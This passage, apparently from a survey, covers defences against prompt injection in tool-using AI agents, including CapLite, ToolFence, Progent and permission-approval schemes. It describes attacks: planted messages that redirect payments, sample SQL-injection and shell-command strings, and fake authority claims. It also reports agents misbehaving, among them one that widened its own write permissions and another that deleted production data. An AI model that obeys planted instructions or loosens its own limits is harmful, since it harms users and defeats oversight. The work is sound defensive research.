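  "required": ["recipient", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

With this schema, the host's code rejects a call that has no recipient, gives the amount in words or includes an argument the tool doesn't have. The upper limit catches a misplaced decimal point that turns 100 dollars into 10,000. The lower limit catches negative amounts, which let agents in the Concordat library increase their own budgets.

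These checks take little compute and always give the same result for the same call. But they mostly catch the model's own mistakes, because an attacker can easily supply a well-formed account number and ask for an amount under the limit.

An allowlist of recipients is stricter. If a company pays the same 50 suppliers every month, the host can refuse payments to anyone else, including an attacker with a newly opened account. The list is less practical for an agent that has to pay new suppliers, because someone must add each one first. It also doesn't stop an attacker who is one of the 50 suppliers.

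### Values that another program will interpret

Some arguments are harmless as text but dangerous to the program that receives them:

- **File paths.** A tool that reads bills from one folder might receive `../private/keys.txt`, where `..` means the folder above. Rejecting two dots isn't enough, because a link inside the folder can also lead out of it. The program should work out the file's real location and then check that it is inside the folder.
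- **Database queries.** If a tool looks up suppliers by pasting a name into a query, the name `x' OR '1'='1` can change the query so that it returns every supplier. This is SQL injection, and the tool can prevent it in the usual way, by sending the name separately.
- **Shell commands.** If a tool pastes a file name into a command line, `bill.txt; rm -r backups` runs a second command that deletes the backups. The tool should start the other program directly and hand over the file name as a single argument, so that no shell interprets the semicolon. A name that begins with a hyphen may still act as an option, and the tool has to guard against that too.

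These remedies belong in the tool, and they work only if the tool takes a narrow value such as a name. When a tool accepts a whole SQL query or shell command, there is no fixed part to separate from the model's input, so a checker has to judge what the query or command would do.

Shaw tested a checker of this sort with GPT-5.6 Terra. It rejected destructive SQL and paths that left the permitted folder, and it compared email addresses with an allowlist. One of 43 attacks succeeded without the checker, and one succeeded with it. With so few successes, the test can't show whether the checker helps. The planted query in Shaw's vendor example, `SELECT name, bank_account FROM vendors`, only reads data, so a rule against destructive SQL doesn't block it.

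### A valid payment to the wrong account

Suppose the attacker's message persuades the agent to pay the 100 dollars to account B:

| Check | Result for a payment of 100 dollars to account B |
|---|---|
| Form | Passes, because `ACCOUNT-B` is a well-formed account number |
| Range | Passes, because 100 is below the limit of 500 |
| Safe handling | Passes, because the value contains no path, query or command |
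| Authorisation | Fails, because the bill names account A |

An agent restricted to the tools its task needs can still be attacked through those tools. Li and colleagues divided AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that need an unexpected tool and 85 that hijack the expected one. A tool filter stopped many attacks in the first group but was noticeably weaker against the second.

To check authorisation, the host has to decide which arguments need it and what counts as evidence that the user gave it.

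### Matching values to the request

In *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), a value that decides whom or what an action affects must appear in the user's request, or the user must confirm it. The system is for agents that run on small models, and ordinary code makes all the security decisions.

CapLite first sorts tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions. `get_balance` only reads, while `send_money` changes something. The host refuses any tool that it can't classify. It then sorts the arguments of each tool that changes something, here a tool for scheduling payments:

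| Type of field | Example | Where the value may come from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | `recipient`, `amount` | The request, or the user's confirmation |
| Free text | `subject` | The model, which may draw on anything it has read |
| Time | `date` | The request or a tool result |
| Control | `recurring` (yes or no) | The plan made from the request, or a value in the request |

A field counts as an authority field unless its name or type puts it in another group. Web addresses are authority fields even in read-only tools, because fetching an attacker's address can leak data.

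The agent then works in a fixed order:

1. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It lists up to ten calls, copying arguments from the request or leaving placeholders for values it still has to look up. After this step, nothing can add, remove or reorder the calls that change something.
2. The model makes up to ten read-only calls to gather information.
3. For each placeholder, code extracts possible values from the results and discards authority values that aren't in the request. The model picks from those that remain and can't type in a value of its own.
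4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Code compares every authority value with the request before running the call. The match has to be exact, so a request that mentions 100 does not authorise a payment of 1.

Fixing the list of calls before the model reads any tool results matters as much as matching the arguments to the user's request. If a user asks the agent to pay account A 100 dollars, and a planted message asks for the same payment again, every value in the second payment matches the request, so checking the values would not block it. When the researchers let the model add calls after reading tool results, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, compared with none when the list was fixed.

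#### What the zero covers

Xu and colleagues ran CapLite on AgentDojo with 15 open models of 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 (16.7%) against the undefended agents. Two further attacks designed against CapLite also failed. In one, the attacker told the agent to fetch a web address the attacker controlled. In the other, the attacker planted a record that matched the user's description of a file or event.

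The researchers also recomputed the rules from the logs of 25,452 episodes, checked every executed call, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the code enforces the rules as designed, but the check can't detect harm that the rules permit.

Free text is the largest such gap. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a web page, the host makes sure the email goes to Alice. But the model writes the body after reading the page, so an instruction planted there could get it to include a phishing link or a private detail from another file. Planted text can also change a date the plan left open, or the agent's final answer to the user. The attack count excludes 20 AgentDojo pairs in which the attacker only wants that answer to contain a certain sentence. In one example, the agent repeated the sentence.

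#### What it costs

Under attack, the agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of the users' tasks, compared with 50.2% for the undefended agents. Even on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two largest models, the rate fell from 77.9% to 46.2% with CapLite.

Checking values against the request accounts for only a small part of the lost utility. With that check removed on eight of the models, utility under attack rose from 26.1% to 29.6%, and 106 attacks succeeded. Planning is a bigger problem. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the plan lacked a necessary call or contained a wrong one. A fixed list of calls also can't express a task such as "pay every bill in this folder", since the number of payments depends on what the folder contains.

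Another drawback is that CapLite sometimes has to ask the user for confirmation. In the bill example, it would have to ask the user to confirm account A, because the request names the bill but the account number appears only inside it. Such questions contributed to 8% to 12% of the failures, because nobody answered them in the test. When the researchers added a simulated user in one case, a single confirmation was enough to complete the task.

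### Values the agent finds during the task

ToolFence can accept account A without asking, because a request can authorise a source as well as a value. Before the agent reads anything, a separate LLM turns the request into a set of capabilities. A capability is permission to use a particular tool on particular resources, and in ToolFence it also limits the arguments and the number of uses. For the bill, it might look like this:

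```
tool:       send_money
amount:     must equal 100, as the request states
recipient:  must appear in the output of read_file for the named bill
uses:       1
```

The LLM that writes the capabilities receives only the user's request and developer-vetted tool descriptions. For each proposed call, a monitor written in ordinary code then looks for a capability that covers the tool, compares the arguments with the permitted values or sources, and checks that the task has reached the right stage and that the capability has uses left. The monitor reserves a use before running the call, so the agent can't make the same payment twice.

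Account B fails this check because it came from a message, not the bill. It would pass if the attacker could alter the bill. Labels that follow each piece of data can refine the check, but they can't detect a forged bill.

#### Steps that the request didn't mention

A list of capabilities written in advance will often be incomplete. A user may ask the agent to attach a file from a cloud drive to an email reply, and the agent may find that it has to search several folders first. CapLite has a separate reading stage for such lookups, but it can't add a call that changes something if the list left that call out.

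When ToolFence finds no capability for a call, it can hold the call and ask another LLM, isolated from the agent, whether the step is necessary for the user's request. If this second LLM approves, the host adds a capability and the agent must propose the call again so the monitor can check the call's arguments.

Li and colleagues measured each part's contribution using Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark that includes poisoned tool results and poisoned memories. Without the reviewer, the attack success rate barely changed (from 5.1% to 4.8%), but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. Without the argument checks, the attack success rate rose to 24.0% and utility hardly changed. The argument checks provide most of the security, and the reviewer keeps them from blocking too much legitimate work.

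#### Results on four kinds of attack

These are the results for agents running Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Where the attack sits | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ToolFence | Change in utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 21.2% | 0% | −2.0 points |
| ASB | Tool results and memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | −4.3 points |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | −1.8 points |
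| AgentLAB | Several records, over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | −1.3 points |

ToolFence's AgentDojo result is impressive because utility without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. Under attack, utility rose from 55.2% to 62.1% because injections no longer diverted the agent. However, the attacks used six known styles of injection, and none was tailored to ToolFence.

AgentLAB is harder because an automated attacker wrote and refined its attack texts in advance, and each attack spreads its story over several records that the agent reads during a task. By the time the agent proposes the harmful call, it looks like a necessary step. On Llama 3.3 70B, 38.3% of these attacks still succeeded.

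According to Li and colleagues, the reviewer can then approve a capability that is too broad. ToolFence also saves the general form of approved capabilities, without the values, for reuse in later tasks. This halves the number of reviews, but it might let a reviewer's mistake affect more than one task.

### When the attacker's value is in the request

CapLite and ToolFence both treat the user's request as trustworthy, so they offer no protection if the attacker can get an account number into it.

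Li and colleagues tested successively stricter capabilities on 285 unauthorised calls. A capability that named only the tool let through 89%. Also restricting the source of the arguments lowered this to 81%, adding the stage of the task lowered it to 41%, and adding a limit on the number of uses lowered it to under 2%. The researchers had added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls to the test set, which partly explains why the last two restrictions blocked so many calls. All five remaining calls came from one AgentDojo task, where the request gives the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord. The check passes because the number is in the request. To block these calls, the host would need outside evidence, such as a confirmed record of the landlord's bank details.

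An attacker may not need to deceive the user if the host confuses other people's messages with the user's. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked a working installation of OpenClaw through email, group chats, files and code repositories. All 15 group chat attacks succeeded on each of the five models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest attack success rate overall. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model with the same label as messages from its owner.

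One of these attacks asked the agent to send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. If a host took that message as the request, a check like CapLite's would find the wallet address in it and approve the transfer. The host therefore must verify who sent a message before it treats its contents as authorisation.

### Who writes the policy

Even a monitor that enforces its policy perfectly lets attacks through if the policy is too loose, and stops the agent from doing its work if the policy is too strict.

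CapLite derives its policy from fixed rules about names and types, so the policy is predictable and takes little compute to produce. Xu and colleagues compared it with labels from an LLM. The two matched on all 74 tools and on 57 of the 79 arguments to tools that change something. CapLite was stricter on five arguments. The other 17 were dates, times and settings that the LLM labeled as authority fields. CapLite didn't classify any authority field as free text, which would have been the most dangerous error. But the method depends on sensible names. If a developer put the recipient of a payment in a field called `note`, CapLite would treat it as free text.

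#### Policies from the agent's own model

Several defences have the agent's own model write the policy. In Progent, for example, the model writes rules from the user's request and updates them after each call. Xu and colleagues tested Progent on the same 15 models and found that 676 attacks succeeded, including at least one against each of 14 models. Utility without attacks also fell from 59.4% to 43.8%, so the policies were too loose in some places and too strict in others.

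In this test, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 14.2% for the one with 32 billion, probably because larger models are also better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. The test included no leading commercial models. Its results also don't apply directly to ToolFence, where a separate model writes the policy before it has seen any untrusted text.

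#### Checking a policy with a solver

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to look for gaps in a policy before anyone uses it. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. ActGov describes every call by a fixed set of fields, each with a limited number of possible values. Separate fields record whether the call sends data outside, where an argument came from, and whether the user still has to approve something.

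An LLM drafts rules over these fields from tool descriptions, examples of normal work and attacks that got through. The solver then searches for a counterexample:

a combination of field values *r* such that the policy allows *r*, but *r* breaks a stated safety requirement

If the solver finds a combination of values that violates the requirement, the LLM revises the rules. If no such combination exists, the policy meets the requirement in every case. An administrator reviews the result. The solver isn't needed while the agent runs.

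The proof applies to the fields, which may be wrong. Code fills in some of them, but an LLM has to fill in others, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email. If the LLM labels an account number from the email as the user's choice, a correct policy allows the payment. The proof also covers only the requirements that someone wrote down.

In tests on AgentDojo with four models, no attacks succeeded. Utility without attacks fell on all four, for example from 0.857 to 0.714 on Qwen3.6-flash and from 0.653 to 0.612 on GPT-4o mini. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. The utility scores without attacks on AgentDyn are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that the test used all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks. If so, it included tasks that had helped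 shape the policy.

The policies worked badly outside the settings they were written for. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's tasks under a policy developed on AgentDyn, but only 10% under one developed on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, utility dropped from 0.755 under its own policy to 0.224 under the AgentDyn policy. No attacks succeeded in either case, because the policies refused most of what they didn't recognise. That is the safer way to fail, but an agent would soon stop working if a company added new tools.

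Human review and the choice of model also made a difference. The main AgentDyn results come from rules that GPT-5.5 drafted over ten rounds with human review. With five automated rounds and less training data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a policy that allowed 53% of the tasks, while policies from two other models allowed 28% and 32%. All of them kept attack success below 1%, so measuring attack success alone would not have shown this difference.

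#### Enforcing a policy while the model writes

A diffusion language model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it in several steps, whereas an ordinary LLM writes one token at a time. In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) use these revisions to enforce a policy during generation. Their system, CoDA, finds tool names and sensitive arguments in each draft and rules out any value the policy forbids. If a draft would share a report with Eve but the policy permits only Alice, the next draft can't contain Eve's name in the recipient field.

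With CoDA, the agent's utility under attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks was 66.7%. It was 35.5% when the researchers applied the same policy only at the last step, probably because the rest of the call no longer fitted the corrected value. They didn't compare CoDA with the more usual approach of having the host refuse a call and let the model try again.

Cardei and colleagues attacked the system adaptively, with up to 100 attempts per scenario. No attack succeeded on any of the four AgentDojo suites when the system used hand-refined policies. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Opus 5 wrote the policies, attacks succeeded in 9% to 12.5% of the banking scenarios, compared with 78% for the undefended agent.

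CoDA's banking rules have a weakness in cases like the bill example, because they take the permitted recipients from the user's request and can't take them from a file. If the request contains no account number, CoDA doesn't check the recipient, and a payment to account B would go through unless another rule stopped it. CapLite asks the user in this situation.

The hand-refined policies had the same limitation and still stopped every attack. Their utility on the banking tasks was 44%, compared with 51% to 55% for the model-written policies, so they may simply have blocked more actions. Cardei and colleagues treat them as an upper bound because people had revised them based on test results.

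The method makes tasks take longer. With the hand-refined policies, the average task took 7.4 seconds instead of 4.7 on the banking suite and 18.6 instead of 6.3 on the office suite. Writing a policy with an LLM took another 5 to 9 seconds per task.

### Calls that rules can't decide

A rule can check that an email is going to Alice, but not whether the email reveals something she shouldn't know. A developer can hand calls that need this kind of judgement to another model or to a person.

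#### Model judges

A model judge receives the user's request and the proposed call and checks whether the call follows from the request. It can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. But it adds delay, sometimes allows harmful calls and blocks legitimate ones, and may be manipulated by text in the call that an attacker influenced.

In Li and colleagues' test on ASB, a judge that reviewed every call cut attack success from 45.4% to 7.0%. It made 2.8 decisions per task, and tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence. ToolFence, which consults its reviewer only when no capability covers a call, averaged 0.9 decisions per task, and tasks took 1.8 times as long as with no defence. Its attack success rate was also slightly lower, at 5.1%. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. For most agents, it therefore makes sense to use rules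 for routine calls and the judge for the rest.

Shaw's judge did worse. It missed the only successful attack, and the number of harmless tasks that failed rose from 4 to 6 out of 52. Only one of the judge's 367 decisions concerned a harmful call, so the test gives almost no evidence of how well the judge detects attacks. It gives better evidence about false alarms. The judge blocked 6% of legitimate calls, including some where it reported high confidence. Shaw recommends that developers choose a cut-off based on how many false alarms they can accept, instead of using the judge's default.

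#### Allow, review or block

Zhao and colleagues tested a defence for OpenClaw that sorts calls into three groups. The host runs an allowed call at once, holds a call marked for review until a person approves it, and refuses a blocked call. Fixed rules sort each call based on the tool, its arguments and what has already happened in the session. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. For example, a shell command might need review, while a command that downloads something and also disguises its contents is blocked.

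With GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% of the 169 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded with the defence, which also screens incoming text. In 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls. The host blocked one and sent eight for review, so it would have asked the user a question about once every 15 tasks.

Most developers should expect worse results than these. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for the dangers in their benchmark, such as access to wallets and changes to the firewall, and those rules didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. One of the seven requires review whenever an agent reads, searches or sends email, so an agent that mainly handles email would stop far more often. The researchers also got the zero by counting an attack as stopped once it reached review, which assumes that the reviewer says no. Zhao and colleagues give no figures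 for the added delay, and when a person has to answer, the delay depends mostly on how soon that person sees the question.

#### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission requests may start to approve them without reading them. Li and colleagues write that users accept "the vast majority of permission prompts", citing Anthropic's March 2026 post about its coding agent.

Most of the calls people review are legitimate, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention. In Zhao and colleagues' run of ordinary tasks, approving all eight reviewed calls would have been correct. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attack, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and still lets every attack through. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to plant harmful calls among the ordinary ones and see whether people approve more of the harmful calls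 as the number of requests grows.

The same arithmetic makes fatigue likely, because careful reading almost never changes the answer and users have little reason to keep doing it. Rules that settle routine calls make the remaining questions rarer, and users are more likely to answer a question carefully if it comes up once in 15 tasks than if it comes up at every step.

The question should also be worded so that the user can check the payment. Few people know their electricity company's account number, so "Pay 100 dollars to ACCOUNT-B?" gives them almost nothing to check. A host that compares the recipient with the bill can instead show "The bill names ACCOUNT-A, but this payment goes to ACCOUNT-B. Continue?" The approval should then cover only that recipient and amount, and the host should request a new one if the agent changes either.

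## Restricting which tools and resources an agent can reach

The host has to check a call's arguments only if the agent can make the call. If an agent that answers questions about bills has no payment tool, the host doesn't need to compare account B with the bill. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its task requires.

Since screening can't reliably keep hostile text away from the model, the developer should plan for an attacker who already controls everything the model writes. Each restriction takes something different away from that attacker:

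| Restriction | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | Every action that needs the tool | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| A read-only or narrower tool | Changes, or changes outside a fixed range | Whatever the tool can still read or do |
| A scoped credential | Other accounts, systems and operations | Anything the credential covers until it expires |
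| A file sandbox | Files outside the permitted folders | Files inside them, and tools that run elsewhere |
| A network allowlist | Direct contact with other servers | Permitted sites that accept messages or uploads |

### Tools, credentials, files and networks

Leaving a tool off the model's list prevents its use only if the host also refuses calls to it. The model can still write a call to an unlisted tool, either by mistake or because a planted instruction names it.

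Many tools can do more than the task needs. A developer can replace a tool that runs any database query with one that looks up a single invoice, or let a mail tool save drafts but not send them. A connected service can also gain abilities. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, notes that an update may add a write action to a connector that could previously only read. It advises blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them.

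A scoped credential limits the agent at the service, so the limit holds even if an attacker bypasses the host. At PocketOS, the token that the agent found was enough to delete production data. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one task and one resource and are kept outside the model's context. In an emergency, the team has to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials, because a token can stay valid after the task ends and revoking it doesn't stop work already under way.

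With a file sandbox, the operating system blocks access to anything outside certain folders. This suits an agent with a shell, because the restriction applies to every program the agent starts and the host doesn't have to work out what a command would do. The sandbox doesn't restrict tools that run outside it. *Agent Guardrails and Controls*, from the payments company Block, gives the example of a poisoned email that leads a sandboxed agent to commit malicious code through another connected tool.

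A network allowlist stopped every leak in Lan and colleagues' test, but data can also leak through a site the agent legitimately needs. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to set up a project with a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which leaks when the agent publishes the project. The researchers observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, without any attacker involved. Blocking network access would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from publishing the project, and the researchers expect users to disable such a restriction quickly.

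Tools can also do things that their descriptions omit. In another example from Adam and colleagues, a file-writing tool also reports each file's size to a metrics service. They propose analysing a tool's code in advance to list its effects, such as writing files or contacting servers. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox, and the host sends limits with every call, such as "write only in this project's folder". The code analysis also checks that the developer hasn't missed an operation. In a trial on one existing tool server, it found unprotected effects. The approach depends on tool developers changing their code, which will be slow because thousands of servers already exist.

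Someone has to confirm that each restriction is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth, and later widened the search to about 481 million. Trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before starting the model would have exposed the error with much less work.

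### Listing the permitted tools in the prompt

A developer can also leave every tool visible and tell the model which ones it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with removing the tools it may not use. The study used 507 tools with labels such as "payments" or "analytics". To remove tools, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) passed on only those whose labels matched the agent's role.

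Each of the 200 test tasks was designed to get the agent to use a tool outside its role. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a claim of special authority, and the rest began with a harmless request. In one, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. Without the proxy, the model had 71 to 182 tools to choose from.

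These are the shares of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | All tools visible, no guidance | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Only permitted tools visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

(The paper's abstract attributes rates of 48% to 68% to models with explicit instructions not to use the tools. In the experiment, those rates come from models with no guidance.)

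The list in the prompt helped every model, but by very different amounts, and a developer couldn't have predicted which model would follow it. Claims of authority were the most effective attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeding in 96% of cases without the list and 22% with it. Uppala estimates that with 500 tools, the list would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, whereas the proxy typically added 1.5 milliseconds of latency.

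The first two columns probably overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test of ordinary use, the models could decline to call one. With the list in its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A violation meant choosing a forbidden tool, and the proxy had already removed all forbidden tools, so more tasks or different models would have given the same result. The guarantee depends on the proxy's code, which includes a second check that refuses a forbidden tool if the model names it anyway.

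The zero doesn't show that the agent is safe, because an agent whose role covers payments can still pay account B. The proxy also can't help if someone mislabels a tool, steals the key that signs agents' identities or plants a hostile tool description, or if the agent passes the work to another agent with broader permissions.

Compared with no guidance, filtering raised the share of authorized requests that Llama handled correctly from 73.6% to 82.1%, but lowered Qwen's from 59.3% to 48.6%. The proxy never refused an authorized call, so the changes came from how the models chose among their available tools. When none of its permitted tools could satisfy a request, Llama still called one 71% of the time.

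### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tools that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker may have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content, and the agent will fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three breaks the attack. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that users create the combination without noticing when they connect tools from different sources. A single product can also combine all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private repositories as well as public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open pull requests that exposed what it had read. Loading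 an image or showing the user a link to click can also send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

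Property C is broader than outside communication, so the rule also applies to an agent that deletes files without sending any data out.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a user's email. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

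But useful agents often need all three. People want an email assistant because it can read messages from strangers, search the inbox for background and reply. Meta says such an agent shouldn't run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. It concedes that some highly sought-after uses will still fit badly, such as background processes where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

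Some of Meta's examples keep all three abilities but restrict one. Its travel assistant searches the web, holds the user's private information and makes bookings. The user confirms each booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources. In practice, the rule mainly helps a developer decide where to put a check. If the user approves everything, the agent has all three abilities again.

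An agent can also have different properties at different times. Meta suggests that it could start by browsing the internet without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that went back online would have both the attacker's instructions and the private data in its context. Starting a new session clears the context, but not necessarily the long-term memory, where Gao and colleagues' attack stored its instructions.

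Block proposes a related restriction that the host applies while the agent runs. Because a tool's result may have prompted the agent's next call, the host runs that call only if a rule permits it to follow the earlier tool. Otherwise the host asks the user or stops. It also deletes old tool results whenever the user sends a new message. Block was still building a prototype when it described the design. A task with many steps would need many rules, and an instruction in a deleted result could survive if the agent had repeated it in a reply.

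The Rule of Two is aimed at prompt injection, and an agent that complies with it can still do great damage. To delete the database, the PocketOS agent needed only access to a sensitive system and the ability to change it, not hostile input. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that the rule doesn't cover.

### Permissions for a single task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover everything users might ask for, so it is too broad for almost every individual request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to write a new policy for each request and update it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code checks every call against the current policy and blocks any that the policy doesn't allow.

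Their example is a request to carry out the tasks listed in a certain email:

1. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The LLM proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post there.
3. Once the agent has looked up the name, the LLM limits posting to that recipient.
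4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the LLM falls for it, it proposes adding the tool that sends email.

The legitimate request for Slack and the attacker's request for email both reach the LLM as text in a tool result. Progent doesn't try to tell them apart automatically. Instead, it separates updates that add permissions from updates that don't. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

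*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If a solver finds a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not, the update needs approval. Without approval, an update can therefore only shrink permissions, even if an attacker controls the LLM that writes it.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 1.0% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% against the undefended agent. On ASB, the rate was 3.9% instead of 70.3%. The agent remained about as useful on both benchmarks. The system approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests, so the figures show how well GPT-4o writes policies. They don't test the guarantee, which requires somebody to refuse the bad expansions. The initial policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection was in place before the agent had read anything hostile.

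When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone or add a malicious address.

In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval, which would be a small burden. But the setup permitted all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so the agent never had to request them. A stricter starting policy would produce more approval requests.

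*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its own limits. The solver check addresses this if expansions need real approval, but the weakness remains if approval is automatic. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the update step with automatic approval, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. The model that writes the policies matters too. Attack success stayed below 5% with each policy model Shi and colleagues tried, whereas Xu and colleagues recorded hundreds of successful attacks when smaller open models wrote their own policies.

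#### Certificates based on the user's message

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) derive a short-lived certificate from each user request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the records those actions may affect and when the permission expires. If the user asks "show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies", the certificate covers reading and summarizing, so the host hides the export tool even though the agent's credential would allow exports. A certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, and text from attachments, web pages or tool results can't add anything to it.

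The host also checks each call's arguments against the certificate. On 54 attack tasks, three open models proposed unsafe calls in 50–93% of cases when all tools were visible. Hiding the unnecessary tools lowered this only to 44–70%, because the models could still misuse the visible ones, for example by reading more than the user had asked for. The argument check rejected all the remaining unsafe calls.

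The complete system did much worse when models had to write the certificates themselves. In 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks, it executed no unsafe actions but saved 40 unsafe drafts for later review. It finished none of the 108 legitimate tasks outright. In 36 of those it produced a draft for someone to approve, and in most of the others the model wrote a malformed call. Because the system completed so little, the absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that it can tell good calls from bad ones.

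Most of the unsafe drafts got through because the certificates were too vague. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate had no limit tight enough to catch it. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the recorded trials under stricter rules, this eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

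#### When a task turns out to need more

Zhu and Wang handle some tasks that change partway through by splitting them. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete whichever one the user approves, the first certificate allows only reading and summarizing. Once the user chooses a record, the host issues a second certificate for deleting it.

This works because the user comes back to make the choice. In the Slack example, the new needs come from an email, which can't authorize anything under Zhu and Wang's rules, so the agent has to stop and ask. OpenAI also recommends pausing for approval when a task outgrows its original scope. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may both be permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which wasn't part of the job.

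If the host refuses every expansion, the agent can't finish tasks like the one in the email, but if the host asks about each one, users may stop reading the questions. Progent lets a developer choose for each tool. For example, the host can automatically approve access to trusted local data and ask about everything else. This is a sensible compromise for an agent that can't send data out, but automatic access to private files would complete the lethal trifecta for an agent that already reads strangers' messages and can post online.

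### Keeping the agent away from its own limits

Some agents have a tool for changing their own settings, which may include their restrictions. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to create a file. The agent lacked permission to write in the user's home directory, so it added the directory to its own list of permitted locations and then wrote the file.

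They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with requests that involved six protected settings, such as who may message the agent and which network address it listens on. Half of the requests named the change. The others described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. All of them gave the agent permission to change its settings. The table shows how often it saved a protected change:

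| Defence | Request names the change | Request describes only a goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Prompt that forbids changing the six settings, by name | 0 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Prompt that forbids the six effects, without naming settings | 19 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Check inside the settings tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Each prompt stopped the requests that resembled its own wording but none of the others. With the two prompts combined, the agent still saved 4 protected changes in 36 cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers used only six different requests of each type and repeated them. But Rahman and Kim found the same pattern with disguised injections, where a few words in a rule determined whether it worked.

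The check blocks protected changes even when the owner asks for them, because a stranger's message can reach the agent through the same channels and the tool has no way to identify who made a request. This is inconvenient for an owner who wants looser limits, who has to edit the settings file directly.

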